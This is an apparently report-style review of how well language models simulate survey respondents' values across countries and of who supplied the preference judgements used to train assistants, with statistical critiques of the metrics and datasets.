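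*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) proposes a direct test of these patterns, called the self-correlation distance. Libovický asked each of four small open models 143 WVS questions in a single conversation and repeated this many times, treating each conversation as one simulated respondent. He then calculated the correlation between every pair of questions across conversations, did the same across real respondents, and measured how far apart the two sets of correlations were.

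With the settings that suited it best, the model Mistral came close to the average American answers. Its mean squared difference from them was 0.022, on answers scaled from 0 to 1. The same measure gives 0.009 between the United States and Britain and 0.069 between Germany and Iran, so by this standard Mistral looked like another Western country. Its self-correlation distance from Americans was 1.62, however, while the distances between human populations ran from 0.64 (China and Iran) to 0.95 (the United States and Iran). By that standard it resembled no country in the study. (The published distances must be rescaled in some way, because 143 questions would otherwise produce much larger numbers, so only the comparison between them is informative.)

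Mistral's answers were too tightly connected. Many real people hold combinations of views that don't fit a neat profile, and the model produced too few of these combinations. Libovický found excessive distances for all four models, but the models are small and now old, and he didn't give them descriptions of different people to imitate.

The problem persists when a much stronger model is given descriptions of real people. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024, since revised with newer models) simulated 1,052 American adults with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Among the real participants, the average strength of the correlation between two survey questions was 0.12. In the simulations, it was 0.36 when the model received only demographic facts. When the model also received each person's survey answers and a two-hour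 interview, it fell to 0.21, which is still far too high.

### The Value Inequity Index

Besides the evenness index, which describes people, Jiang and colleagues designed the Value Inequity Index to measure how evenly a model's accuracy is spread across groups of people. They divide the 800 people in the test set by a characteristic such as income, calculate the model's accuracy for each group, and take the standard deviation of those accuracies. They repeat this for other characteristics and average the results. A lower average means more equal accuracy. (The number of characteristics is 13 in the paper's text, but the published average covers 16.)

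Global training reduced the overall spread from 2.97 to 2.22 percentage points, but the effect varied by characteristic. The improvement was largest for continents, where the spread fell from 5.55 to 3.31. For countries it fell only from 3.47 to 3.03, and between citizens and noncitizens it rose from 2.44 to 3.51.

The index mixes how well the model has learned each group's answers with how predictable those answers are. Suppose a program always gives each group's most common answer. If one group splits 90/10 and another 60/40, the program is 90 percent accurate for the first and 60 percent for the second, and its index is 15. It is not biased in any ordinary sense, because it treats both groups alike and makes the best possible guess for each. A model that is 75 percent accurate for both groups gets a perfect index of 0, yet it does much worse than the program for the 90/10 group (a skill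 of −1.5) and better for the 60/40 group (0.38). A developer could therefore lower the index just by making a model less accurate for the more predictable group.

This also complicates comparisons between models on the same test. Llama-3.1-70B and a version of GPT-4o both had an overall accuracy of 63.7 percent, but their indices were 1.94 and 2.87. Jiang and colleagues take this to mean that GPT-4o represents people's values less equitably. They could be right, but GPT-4o may instead have predicted more of the easy answers in homogeneous groups, while Llama did relatively better in divided ones. Without a majority baseline for each group, we can't tell which explanation is correct.

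Chance also contributes to the differences in accuracy between countries. Eight hundred people from more than sixty countries is about a dozen per country. Even if a model were equally good everywhere, its accuracy would vary by more than a point between groups that small, which is a noticeable part of the spread of about 3 points between countries.

The overall fall in the index is still good news, because the same people took both tests and overall accuracy rose. The model improved mainly on the groups it had predicted worst. The index doesn't show how much of the remaining 2.22 anyone could remove. The standard deviation of the groups' skill scores, rather than of their accuracies, would come closer to measuring bias.

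Groups also differ in how consistently people hold their own opinions. Park and colleagues asked their participants the same questions again two weeks later. The share of repeated answers differed by 5.2 percentage points between the most and least consistent political groups. The accuracy of their best prompted simulation also differed by 5.2 points across political groups, while a simulation given only demographic facts had a gap of 7.9 points. The accuracy gap may therefore come partly from differences in people's own consistency, rather than entirely from the model.

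### Reporting results so that they can be compared

In *SocioBench*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had models play respondents from the International Social Survey Programme, which covers more than 30 countries. The models' accuracy was 30 to 40 percent, compared with 22 percent for random guessing. Accuracy was lower for African respondents than for Europeans, North Americans and people from Oceania. It was also lower on health than on citizenship, which Wang and colleagues attribute to gaps in the models' training data. They may be right, but the study has no majority baseline for any continent or topic. Answers in the survey cluster on a few options, so the differences in accuracy might come from stronger clustering in some places and on some topics.

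The simplest remedy is to report each country's majority baseline next to the model's accuracy there. Researchers should take the most common answers from people outside the test set, because otherwise the baseline is built from the answers it is supposed to predict. For the 1,052 Americans studied by Park and colleagues, the sample's own most common answers were right 59.3 percent of the time, while those from the public General Social Survey were right 56.3 percent of the time, on a slightly smaller set of questions.

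*When Synthetic Users Fail* goes further by splitting the real respondents in half and building its baselines from one half, including one that uses only a person's country and another that uses all the demographic facts the model receives. It also checks whether exact-match accuracy is too harsh on long scales, where guessing 6 for someone who said 7 counts as a complete miss. The models still did worse than the demographic baseline when near misses got credit. On the WVS questions, their average error was between 1.83 and 2.05 scale points, against 1.74 for the baseline, and their log-loss was also worse.

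Accuracy should be reported with a measure of the distance between the predicted and real distributions, because a model can match the overall distribution closely and still predict individual answers poorly. *When Synthetic Users Fail* first asked Claude Haiku 4.5 for a single answer per person, which produced a distribution far from the real one, with a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.38 (0 is a perfect match). When it asked for probabilities instead, the divergence fell to 0.05, but the option the model rated most likely was the person's real answer only 27 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the demographic baseline.

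Measuring how useful a model's predictions would be to a pollster is another way to separate agreement from skill. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) estimates how much weight a model's predictions should get when a researcher combines them with real answers. On 40 of 133 questions from a US election survey, the best weight was zero. For the 2024 presidential vote, the model gave nearly the same answer for everyone, so its predictions couldn't help distinguish between voters. But highly accurate predictions can also be useful. On whether people were registered to vote, the model was right 95 percent of the time and its predictions got a weight of 0.49, well above the average of 0.13.

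None of these corrections accounts for people answering inconsistently. When Park and colleagues repeated their General Social Survey questions after two weeks, participants gave the same answer 79.5 percent of the time. It seems unfair to expect a model to predict people's answers much better than people repeat them, so some studies divide a model's accuracy by the rate at which participants repeat their answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a second US dataset, of 2,058 people, for which this adjustment raises accuracy from about 0.72 to 0.88.

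Dividing by the retest figure makes every score look better, including the score for knowing nothing. In the data of Park and colleagues, the sample's most common answers would get 0.75. A better adjustment subtracts the majority baseline first:

adjusted skill = (accuracy − baseline) / (retest − baseline).

The table applies both methods to their results.

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy ÷ retest | Adjusted skill |
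|---|---|---|---|
| Sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuned open model, interview and survey answers | 75.2% | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Participants two weeks later | 79.5% | 1 | 1 |

A model given only demographic facts scores three quarters as high as human consistency. When the baseline is subtracted from both scores, that ratio falls to a twentieth, while a model given the interview reaches half. Demographic facts alone therefore barely improve prediction, while richer information about a person clearly helps.

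A model's accuracy can, however, exceed the retest figure. If a respondent says yes on 80 percent of occasions, two of their answers will match 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but a model that always predicts yes will be right 80 percent of the time. Adjusted skill can therefore be above 1 without there being an error.

This adjustment isn't yet available for comparisons between countries. Park and colleagues studied only Americans, and only in English, and the WVS draws new respondents for each wave. Re-interviewing a few hundred respondents in each of several countries after two weeks would show whether people in some countries answer less consistently than people in others. Without such data, a low skill score in Kenya could mean that the model represents Kenyans' values poorly, or that many Kenyans would answer differently if interviewed again.

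## How much values differ between countries and within them

A model trained on survey answers that include none from Kenyans has to predict Kenyans' answers from other people's. The loss in accuracy depends on how much Kenyans differ from the people in the training data and from each other. Nationality explains little of the variation in answers to most single questions, yet a person's answers to a whole questionnaire are usually enough to tell which country they live in.

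### What nationality explains about one answer

Statisticians split the variance of an answer (its average squared distance from the mean) into two parts:

total variance = variance between countries + average variance within countries.

The share of variance that country explains is the variance between countries divided by the total variance. For a yes-or-no question, the total variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of people who say yes. In the WVS, 89 percent of Moroccans and 33 percent of Americans said religion was "very important". If we count that answer as yes and weight both countries equally, the pooled share is 61 percent and the total variance is 0.61 × 0.39, or 0.238. Each country is 28 percentage points from the pooled share, so the variance between them is 0.28², or 0.078, which is about a third of the total.

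Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. They analyzed three datasets that measure values in different ways. One covered students and teachers in 67 countries, and the others were representative samples from 19 European countries and from 62 countries in the World Values Survey (WVS). People nearly everywhere gave high ratings to values connected with autonomy, relationships and competence. Only conformity values, such as obedience, seemed likely to be both shared within a country and different between countries.

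*Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* examined whether people in different countries mean the same thing by a value, using examples that participants in several countries gave for each one. In most cases the examples varied more within countries than between them, and participants could usually match an example from abroad to the right value.

Personality varies far more within countries than between them. *Personality traits across countries* compared about 130,000 people from 23 countries on 30 traits. Country explained 1.8 percent of the variance on average, and more than 5 percent for only one trait, liberalism. Country probably explains more of the variance in liberalism because this trait, defined as a readiness to question authority and tradition, is closer to a value than most personality traits are.

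In 2020, Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues combined many survey questions into a single index of cultural distance. They adapted a statistic from genetics that measures the share of variation between populations, and applied it to the World Values Survey answers of 170,247 people in 85 countries. *Social networks are shaped by culturally contingent assessments of social competence* used the index to measure how far foreign students' home countries were from the United States. The students attended an American business school, and the distances ranged from 0.025 to 0.192. On a yes-or-no question, a distance of 0.025 roughly means that 58 percent say yes in one country and 42 percent in the other. A distance of 0.192 corresponds to 72 and 28 percent.

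Researchers often measure cultural distance from the United States because, as *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* notes, Americans are vastly overrepresented in psychology. Measured this way, the index is useful for judging what a model trained on Americans would miss. It is less useful for comparing other countries with each other, because two countries at the same distance from the United States may be close together or far apart.

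### Guessing a person's country from all their answers

Agarwal and colleagues tested how well survey answers identify a person's country. They took 100 respondents each from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, coded each possible answer as a separate feature, and trained a logistic classifier, which adds up the evidence from each answer. It predicted the right country for 89.4 percent of people, compared with 20 percent for random guessing.

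This result is compatible with small differences on each question. Suppose 55 percent of people in country A and 45 percent in country B say yes to a question. The total variance is 0.25 and the variance between the countries is 0.05², or 0.0025, so country explains 1 percent of the variance. If we guessed someone's country from this answer, we would be right 55 percent of the time.

Suppose there are 200 such questions, and within each country a person's answer to one doesn't help predict their answer to another. People in A say yes to 110 questions on average and people in B to 90, with a standard deviation of about 7 in each country. If we guess that anyone with more than 100 yeses is from A and anyone with fewer is from B, we will be right about 92 percent of the time. The guesses are this accurate because individual quirks largely cancel out over many questions, while the difference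 between the countries adds up.

| Number of questions | Variance in the total number of yeses explained by country | People assigned to the right country |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 55% |
| 20 | 17% | 67% |
| 50 | 34% | 76% |
| 100 | 50% | 84% |
| 200 | 67% | 92% |

Real answers are not independent of each other. If each pair of answers had a correlation of just 0.01 within countries, always in the same direction as the difference between countries, accuracy with 200 questions would fall from 92 to 79 percent. The real classifier's high accuracy suggests that its five countries differ by much more than 10 points on some questions, as Morocco and the United States do on religion.

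The five countries are also far apart, and telling Norwegians from Swedes would be harder. Some of the classifier's accuracy may have nothing to do with values, because it can identify a country from a question that the national team left out or worded differently, just as it can from an opinion. The classifier only adds up single answers, so its success doesn't prove that countries differ in their patterns of values.

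*Machine Learning Culture* (2025) uses this kind of test to measure the cultural distance from the United States and from China to every other country in the World Values Survey. The more accurately a classifier can tell two countries' respondents apart, the greater the measured distance between those countries.

How much a missing country matters therefore depends on what the model is used for. If a model had no data from A and its predictions for A matched the answers of people in B, it would be off by 10 percentage points on each question, which is tolerable for many purposes. But if it generated complete sets of 200 answers for simulated people in A, about 92 percent of them would look like citizens of B. On questions that divide countries sharply, even a single prediction can be badly wrong. If a model used the American percentages on religion for Morocco, the Wasserstein distance from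 the real ones would be about 0.39, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible error.

### Groups within four Asian cultures

Values also differ by age, region and ethnicity, and a sample can miss a group within a country as easily as it can miss a whole country. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) compared differences between countries with differences within them, using a new dataset called Re3Culture. It covers more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, with at least 150 from each.

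The team recruited participants through local annotation companies because Prolific, one of the largest academic recruitment platforms, had only dozens of potential participants in China and in Singapore. Participants had to be at least somewhat familiar with language models and have a lasting connection to the culture, which the team judged from their nationality, ethnicity, residence, language, family background and sense of identity taken together. The team selected people in batches and gave priority to groups that still had too few participants. It balanced the sample by age and gender everywhere, by region in China (across five regions), by capital or metropolitan area versus other places in Japan and South Korea, and by ethnic group in Singapore.

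Yao and colleagues wanted to cover the variety within each culture and don't claim to match national populations exactly. Their rules for who could take part probably affect the comparison. Requiring a strong connection to one culture leaves out people with mixed backgrounds, which may make the cultures look more distinct. Requiring familiarity with language models may leave out some of the oldest and least educated people, which would make each culture look more uniform.

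Participants read 21 short descriptions of a person, such as someone who thinks it is important to be rich, and rated how much they agreed with each from 0 to 5. The researchers averaged the ratings into scores for ten basic values. They then subtracted each participant's average across the ten values from each of that participant's scores, so that the scores show which values a person puts above others. To compare two groups, they averaged the absolute differences between the groups' mean scores on the ten values.

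The average difference was 0.354 points between cultures and 0.306 points between demographic groups within a culture, which is 86 percent as large.

But part of the 0.306 must be chance, because the demographic groups are small. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, two random groups of 30 people (about the size of a Chinese region in this sample) would differ by 0.17 on average even when drawn from the same population. Two groups of 175, about the size of a whole national sample, would differ by only 0.07. After allowing for chance in both numbers, the demographic differences are closer to three quarters of the cultural ones. This calculation is rough because the standard deviation is assumed, but any correction of this kind would make the cultural differences relatively larger.

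Yao and colleagues also tested how well a partial sample can stand in for a whole community. They compared each full sample with random subsets of 20 to 80 percent of its members, with single demographic groups, and with the samples from the other three cultures. Random subsets came closest on average. A single age group or region gave a less accurate picture, and so did people from another culture, even when there were more of them. A second questionnaire and the participants' answers to concrete dilemmas led to the same conclusion. (Language models playing members of the four cultures were also further off than random subsets of real people.)

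Even when the right people are surveyed, their answers depend on how the task is worded. Participants filled in the questionnaire once for themselves and once as most people in their culture would, and the two sets of answers gave different profiles. Beliefs about what others think can be stereotyped or out of date. If a dataset doesn't record which question its respondents answered, it is therefore unclear whether a model is learning people's own values or what others believe those values to be.

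### Country and social position in Europe

Re3Culture has too few people to separate the effect of country from the effects of income, education and religion. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, could do this with the European Social Survey of 2023 and 2024, which has 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. They put the survey's value questions to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, asking each question 20 times and keeping each model's most common answer. They then calculated an alignment score between 0 and 1 for how close each respondent's answers are to the model's.

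Averaged over the ten models, Swedes scored highest and Bulgarians lowest, with a gap of 0.090. Among social characteristics, religion had the widest gap, with Protestants scoring 0.051 higher than Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians. People who felt financially comfortable scored 0.039 higher than those who found it hardest to get by, and women scored 0.010 higher than men. These gaps somewhat exaggerate the importance of country, because the highest and lowest of 30 groups will usually be further apart than the highest and lowest of two or five.

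The share of variance explained is a fairer comparison. Country alone explained 7.3 percent of the variance in people's scores for Mistral Large, 27.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15 and 22 percent for the other models. This was at least as much as all 15 social characteristics explained together. Country and social characteristics combined explained up to 42.8 percent.

An alignment score averages some 45 questions, and small differences between countries add up across them, so these shares look high next to the 1.8 percent for personality traits. In the example with countries A and B, country explains only 1 percent of the variance in each question but 31 percent of the variance in the total over 45 questions.

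The share explained by country also depends on which questions are used. For most models, it was clearly smaller when Wightman and colleagues used only the 21 descriptions that measure basic values. The full set also covers climate change, gay couples' right to adopt, and trust in institutions, and the researchers suggest that answers on such topics reflect a country's political climate and media. This may be why psychologists who study abstract values tend to find small differences between countries. Chatbot users are likely to ask about both kinds of topic.

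An alignment score measures only how close a country's answers are to a model's. Two countries with very different values can therefore get the same score, if their answers are equally far from the model's in opposite directions. The Ghent results show how unevenly models match Europeans, but they may understate how much Europeans differ from each other.

### Could one diverse country stand in for the rest?

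If most variation in values lies within countries, a large and varied country should contain almost every opinion found anywhere. One could then argue that a good sample of Americans or Indians is enough, as long as researchers adjust it to match the population they want to predict. This argument gets some support from the psychologist Patricia Greenfield, who, according to Wightman and colleagues, argued in 2014 that values vary so much within countries because people adapt to local social conditions. If she is right, Bulgarians differ from Swedes mainly because more Bulgarians live in conditions that produce certain values, and a Swede in those conditions would answer like a Bulgarian.

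Wightman and colleagues tested this by giving more weight to people who were unusual for their own country but typical of the whole sample, so that all 30 countries had roughly the same mix of education, income, religion and other characteristics. The countries' populations differ enough for this reweighting to have had a large effect. A program given only respondents' social characteristics could identify their country 35 percent of the time, compared with about 3 percent by guessing.

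Yet reweighting the samples by demographic characteristics hardly reduced the differences between countries. The standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.0249 to 0.0241 for GPT-5.5 and from 0.0315 to 0.0294 for Claude Opus 4.6. The reweighting was imperfect, especially for religion, and Israel's result depended heavily on how the researchers treated people with extreme weights. Unmeasured characteristics could also explain part of the remaining differences. Still, adjusting a Swedish sample for the usual demographic variables would not make it representative of Bulgarians.

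Surveying only one country also fails to show how common an opinion is elsewhere, even if some respondents hold it. A survey of Americans includes plenty of people who call religion very important, but a model couldn't learn from it how common that answer is in Morocco. Researchers could reweight the American responses to match Morocco if they already had the Moroccan percentages, but getting those would require a Moroccan survey.

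In the Ghent study, a method that let the effects of social characteristics vary by country predicted alignment scores only slightly better than one that assumed the same effects everywhere. If this also holds for the answers themselves, a model could learn how education or age affects people's views from a few large samples, and would need only a small sample from each further country to learn the average answers there. This could save a lot of money. The standard error of a yes-or-no percentage is at most 5 points with 100 respondents and 1.6 points with 1,000. Going from no Bulgarian respondents to 100 would then help far more than going from 100 to 1,000.

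It is unclear whether this would work outside Europe. Earlier studies disagree about how much the effects of demographics differ between countries. According to Wightman and colleagues, Miles and Yeh found in 2022 that these effects vary considerably, while Vilar, Liu and Gouveia found in 2020 that culture makes little or no difference to the effects of age and gender.

### When the same answer means different things

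All these comparisons assume that people with the same values give the same answers wherever they live. Survey researchers call this measurement invariance and distinguish three levels. Configural invariance requires that the same questions group together in every country, so that, for example, questions about obedience and good behavior measure one value everywhere. Metric invariance also requires that a given difference in how strongly people hold a value changes their answers by the same amount in every country. Comparing country averages directly requires scalar invariance, which adds the condition that people who hold a value equally strongly choose the same answer on average, whatever their country.

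Differences in how people use answer scales can make countries appear to hold different values when they don't. Suppose half of the people in two countries agree with each of 200 statements, but in one country people say yes automatically one time in ten. Agreement there rises to 55 percent (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5). A program that counts each person's yeses would then identify the right country for 76 percent of people, although the two countries' values are identical. Researchers can detect this habit, called acquiescence, by including pairs of opposite statements, because some people will agree with both. They can also estimate it statistically by separating a general tendency to agree from the differences between values, as Strack and Dobewall did with European Social Survey data from 33 countries.

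Some people prefer the ends of a scale and others the middle. This affects alignment scores, because a model that always picks the midpoint will be closer to people who express themselves mildly, whatever they believe. Wightman and colleagues calculated the scores such a model would get and concluded that these preferences don't explain their main results. But they may have affected the results for two models that often answered near the middle, Mistral Large and a version of Claude Opus (4.7 in the paper's main text, 4.6 in its appendix). If the appendix is right, the highest figure for country, 27.8 percent, may partly reflect how strongly people in different countries express themselves.

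Survey answers can also hide real differences between countries, because people often judge themselves against those around them. Someone of average obedience in a strict country may give the same answer as someone of average obedience in a permissive one. Fischer and Schwartz tested whether this or differences in response style explained the agreement they found between countries, and ruled out both.

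Translation can shift survey results in either direction. The phrase for "very important" may be stronger in one language than in another, and "most people" may suggest neighbors in one place and strangers in another. Careful translation reduces the problem but can't guarantee that the points on an answer scale are equally far apart in every language.

Evidence that survey measures of values are comparable across countries is stronger for Europe than for the world. Wightman and colleagues cite two studies that found the European Social Survey's value descriptions reasonably comparable across countries. They also cite Alemán and Woods (2016), who found that value measures from the World Values Survey lacked even configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. That study tested broad value scales, so single questions may be more comparable. Still, the doubts are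 greatest for the countries that AI datasets most often leave out. If a model predicts Ethiopians' answers poorly, it may be wrong about their values, or it may have failed to reproduce the effects of a translation.

Even comparable questionnaire answers don't show what people would want in a particular situation. Participants in Re3Culture also ranked the values that mattered to them in concrete dilemmas. When Yao and colleagues used a person's questionnaire to predict which of two values that person would rank higher, their predictions were correct about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Some of the errors may have come from the language model that sorted the participants' own labels into the ten basic values. But priorities also changed with the topic. Averaged over the four cultures, conformity ranked above self-direction in questions about law and social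 justice, but far below it in questions about personal life choices.

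## Who supplies the preference judgements that train assistants

Companies train assistants largely on preference data from paid annotators, and don't usually use survey answers. A company uses the annotators' choices to train a reward model, which scores new responses as the annotators would, and then adjusts the assistant until its responses score highly. If the annotators tend to favor a certain kind of advice about marriage, the assistant learns to give that kind of advice to everyone.

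### The contractors behind InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used this method to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. The contractors ranked four to nine responses to each request. The reward model learned from rankings for about 33,000 requests, nearly all in English.

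Only 19 contractors answered a voluntary survey about themselves. The published nationality percentages are consistent with four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans, one person each from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe, and one who skipped the question. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree.

OpenAI's screening test may have influenced the preference judgements more than the workers' nationalities did. Applicants flagged sensitive text and ranked responses, and OpenAI compared their choices with its own researchers' choices, using a soft cutoff of 75 percent agreement. An applicant from Bangladesh who disagreed with the researchers about what counts as offensive was less likely to be hired. The workers hired came from ten nationalities, but their views were probably more alike than that range suggests.

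OpenAI checked whether the reward model had learned only the tastes of particular annotators. It divided the annotators into five groups, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. The model predicted 69.6 percent of choices by the group left out and 72.4 percent of choices by the groups it had trained on. The loss is small, but all five groups came from the same vendors and had passed the same test. Like the random split in WorldValuesBench, this check measures how well a model predicts the responses of new people from the same pool, not those of people outside it.

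The preferences of contract annotators, OpenAI's researchers and OpenAI's customers all shaped InstructGPT. The researchers wrote the instructions that the annotators followed, and most of the requests came from the customers. For much of the project, these customers came off a waitlist that had started with OpenAI employees.

### Anthropic's crowd workers

Anthropic used a narrower pool for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). It recruited US-based workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and later added freelancers from Upwork. Roughly 20 people supplied about 80 percent of the data. The dataset has about 160,000 comparisons, so they must have averaged several thousand each.

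*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) gives demographic figures for a slightly larger core of 28 people. The percentages work out to 19 white people, three Asian, one Black and one Hispanic, plus four who gave another answer or none. None of the 28 was 55 or older.

Anthropic recruited workers from one country because it had tried Mechanical Turk's international workforce and found the quality considerably lower, though it relied on spot checks rather than a systematic study. It also kept workers whose writing was more sophisticated and varied, a standard that favors educated, fluent writers of English.

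Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic didn't select annotators for agreement with its researchers, and the two groups agreed only about 63 percent of the time. Anthropic largely let the annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, so their own values could influence the data more. This makes it more important that they were all in the United States.

Other projects of the period had similar pools. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's annotators were disproportionately white and American. OpenAI hired 56 contractors for *WebGPT* (2021), and five of them supplied about half the data. Raters aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented in Google's *LaMDA* (2022) compared with its likely users. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) used 324 US workers to try to provoke harmful responses from Anthropic's models. Two thirds of them had a college degree, twice the share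 in the US population.

### PRISM

Kirk and colleagues built PRISM to collect preferences from a wider range of people. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people through Prolific and paid them £9 an hour. Participants first described themselves, their values and what they wanted from AI. They were asked to hold six conversations with language models: two on anything they liked, two on something that reflected their values, and two on something controversial in their own community or country. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect", without guidelines on what a good answer was. Each rating is linked to a profile of the person who gave it, so other researchers can study who preferred what.

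In the United States and Britain, Prolific supplied samples matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere the team set up separate studies, mostly one per country, with quotas so that countries with many workers wouldn't dominate the sample. Participants had to be fluent in English and, according to their Prolific records, live in the country where they were born.

The researchers report that participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38, but they list only 74 and 37, so both totals seem to count "prefer not to say" as a country. Of the participants, 26 percent lived in the United States and 23 percent in Britain, while 22.5 percent were born in the United States and 19.5 percent in Britain.

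Most of the other countries had very few participants. Nine participants were born in India, nine in Japan, one in Brazil and one in Malaysia. None of the nine born in India lived there.

The choice of participants affected which models ranked highest. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting 100 people choose one model for everybody. In the US sample, a choice by 100 white participants suited the sample as a whole better than a choice by a representative 100, but it left non-white participants worse off. When people had seen the most popular model alongside up to three others, it was their first choice only 45 percent of the time.

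Model rankings also differed by region. One model fell seven places among the 60 participants born in Asia (not counting the Middle East), and another rose seven places among the 118 born in Africa. Some of this is probably chance, because the groups are small and the researchers' tests showed that rankings by 100 people are noisy.

### Why the number of countries reveals little

One participant is enough to add a country to a dataset's count. PRISM's participants were born in 74 countries, but 23 of those countries have only one participant each. Only nine have more than 20, and those nine supplied 72 percent of the total.

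One way to correct for this is to calculate how often two randomly chosen participants come from the same country. In PRISM this happens about one time in ten, as it would if ten countries had equal shares. The more exact equivalent is 9.6 countries, which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. However, this measure can make a small group look diverse. It is 6.8 for the 18 InstructGPT contractors whose nationality we can infer, four of whom come from the most common country.

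The number of respondents from each country also matters. With nine respondents, the standard error of a yes-or-no percentage can be as high as 17 percentage points, so nine Indians couldn't show whether Indians tend to prefer or reject a type of response unless nearly all of them agreed. A single Brazilian respondent can't show how common a view is among Brazilians.

About half of all people live in India, China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil or Bangladesh, but PRISM has only 43 participants who were born there and, as far as its records show, none who lived there. Its religious make-up is also unusual, with 31 Muslims, five Hindus and 762 people who described themselves as non-religious.

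A dataset that covers fewer countries can reveal more about each one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes Community Alignment, a dataset that covers five countries, including India and Brazil, with an average of about 700 annotators per country. The table compares the main datasets, including two from 2026 that earlier sections introduced.

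| Dataset | Year | People | Countries | Source of participants | Representative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | About 40 | 10 known nationalities | Upwork, Scale AI | No |
| Anthropic, helpfulness and harmlessness | 2022 | About 20 gave 80% of the data | 1 | Mechanical Turk, Upwork | No |
| Anthropic, red teaming | 2022 | 324 | 1 | Mechanical Turk, Upwork | No |
| PRISM | 2024 | 1,500 | 74 by birth, 37 by residence | Prolific | Roughly, in the US and Britain only |
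| Community Alignment | 2026 | About 3,500 | 5 | Annotators in each country | Balanced by age, gender and ethnicity |
| Re3Culture | 2026 | Over 700 | 4 | Local annotation companies | Balanced by age, gender and region or ethnicity |
| PLURAL | 2026 | 2,000 | 20 | Existing survey; language models wrote the comparisons | By sex, age and education |

PRISM's representative samples of the US and Britain matched the census on each characteristic separately but not on combinations of characteristics. The US sample, for example, contained no Asian women aged 45 to 54. Attacks on the study's website also interrupted some participants, and Prolific gave their places to others before they returned. When Kirk and colleagues rebalanced both samples, each shrank to fewer than 250 people, and the British one still had too few older people.

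### Why the pools are so narrow

The most basic constraint is where the platforms have workers. About 100,000 people on Prolific met PRISM's two conditions, and 70 percent of them lived in the United States or Britain. All 6,584 who qualified in Africa lived in South Africa. Only 32 people qualified in Asia, excluding Israel, and PRISM recruited 18 of them, so better quotas could have added at most 14 more people there.

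Mechanical Turk has a different skew. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) cites a 2018 estimate that 75 percent of its workers were in the United States and 16 percent in India. (The project hadn't asked its own annotators where they lived, and gave the platform's figures instead.)

Prolific's reach has grown since PRISM. For a 2026 study, Agarwal and colleagues found dozens of evaluators on the platform in each of India, Brazil and Japan, but not enough in Malaysia or Zimbabwe. Yao and colleagues also found too few in China and Singapore.

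Language and equipment requirements narrowed the pool further. PRISM's instructions were in English, and 59 percent of its participants were native speakers. The task also required a laptop or desktop computer, which excluded people who go online only by phone. In poorer countries, people who speak fluent English, own a computer and know of a British recruitment website are unlikely to hold values typical of their country.

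PRISM budgeted about £14,850 to pay participants, or £9.90 each, so paying another thousand people at the same rate would have cost about £10,000. Payments were a smaller obstacle than finding those people, translating the task and checking work in other languages, which would probably have cost far more. Payment by the task probably also helps a few fast workers supply most of a dataset. Anthropic found that its workers on Mechanical Turk, which pays by the task, produced data much faster than those on Upwork, whom it could easily pay by the hour.

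Some of the narrowness is deliberate. OpenAI kept its team small so that researchers could stay in close contact with full-time contractors. It also said it couldn't legally hire contractors by demographic criteria, which ruled out quotas. Instead, it asked applicants for which cultural groups they felt able to recognize sensitive topics. Anthropic recruited only in the United States for quality reasons. Studying one country is reasonable if the results are meant for that country, but companies offer their assistants almost everywhere.

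### What companies disclose

The 2022 papers give more detail about annotators than most of what the companies have published since. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) examined the public documents released up to August 2025 for six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. OpenAI had published no new information about its annotators for GPT-4 or any later model. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 mention platforms whose workers choose preferred responses, but don't give the number of workers or their countries.

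Google wrote that it considers diversity of gender, age and ethnicity for "certain" data projects, without making clear whether these include collecting preference data. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 but didn't report how many people made them or who they were. For Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, Chalkidis found no information on how the companies hired annotators.

As of August 2025, the companies that made the later models in this survey had not disclosed how many people supplied preference judgments, where they lived, which languages they worked in, or whether a few of them supplied most of the judgments. The companies may have published more since.

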